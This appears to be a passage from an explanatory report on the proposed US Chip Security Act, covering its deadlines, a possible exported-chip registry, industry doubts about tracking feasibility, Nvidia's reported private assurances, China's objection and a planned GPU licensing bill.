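The Secretary would have 210 days after the bill became law to report on the options, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to make them final. The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This would be a chip registry run by one supplier state, and it would not cover chips inside the United States or chips Huawei makes. The June text does not direct the Secretary to require changes to the hardware, a kill switch or a geofence that would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

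American operators would probably find it easiest to comply, because they could satisfy the law with regular statements, while a foreign competitor might have to admit inspectors. The bill would also do little about remote access, since a chip in Johor would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia already has a product,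 Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across several sites and could indicate which country the chips are in.

China objected in July to the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures that lawmakers wanted in the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures at the start of December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that all three were in the House's final version of the bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days. Foster plans a bill next year that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A verifier would check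 the licence before the chip could connect.
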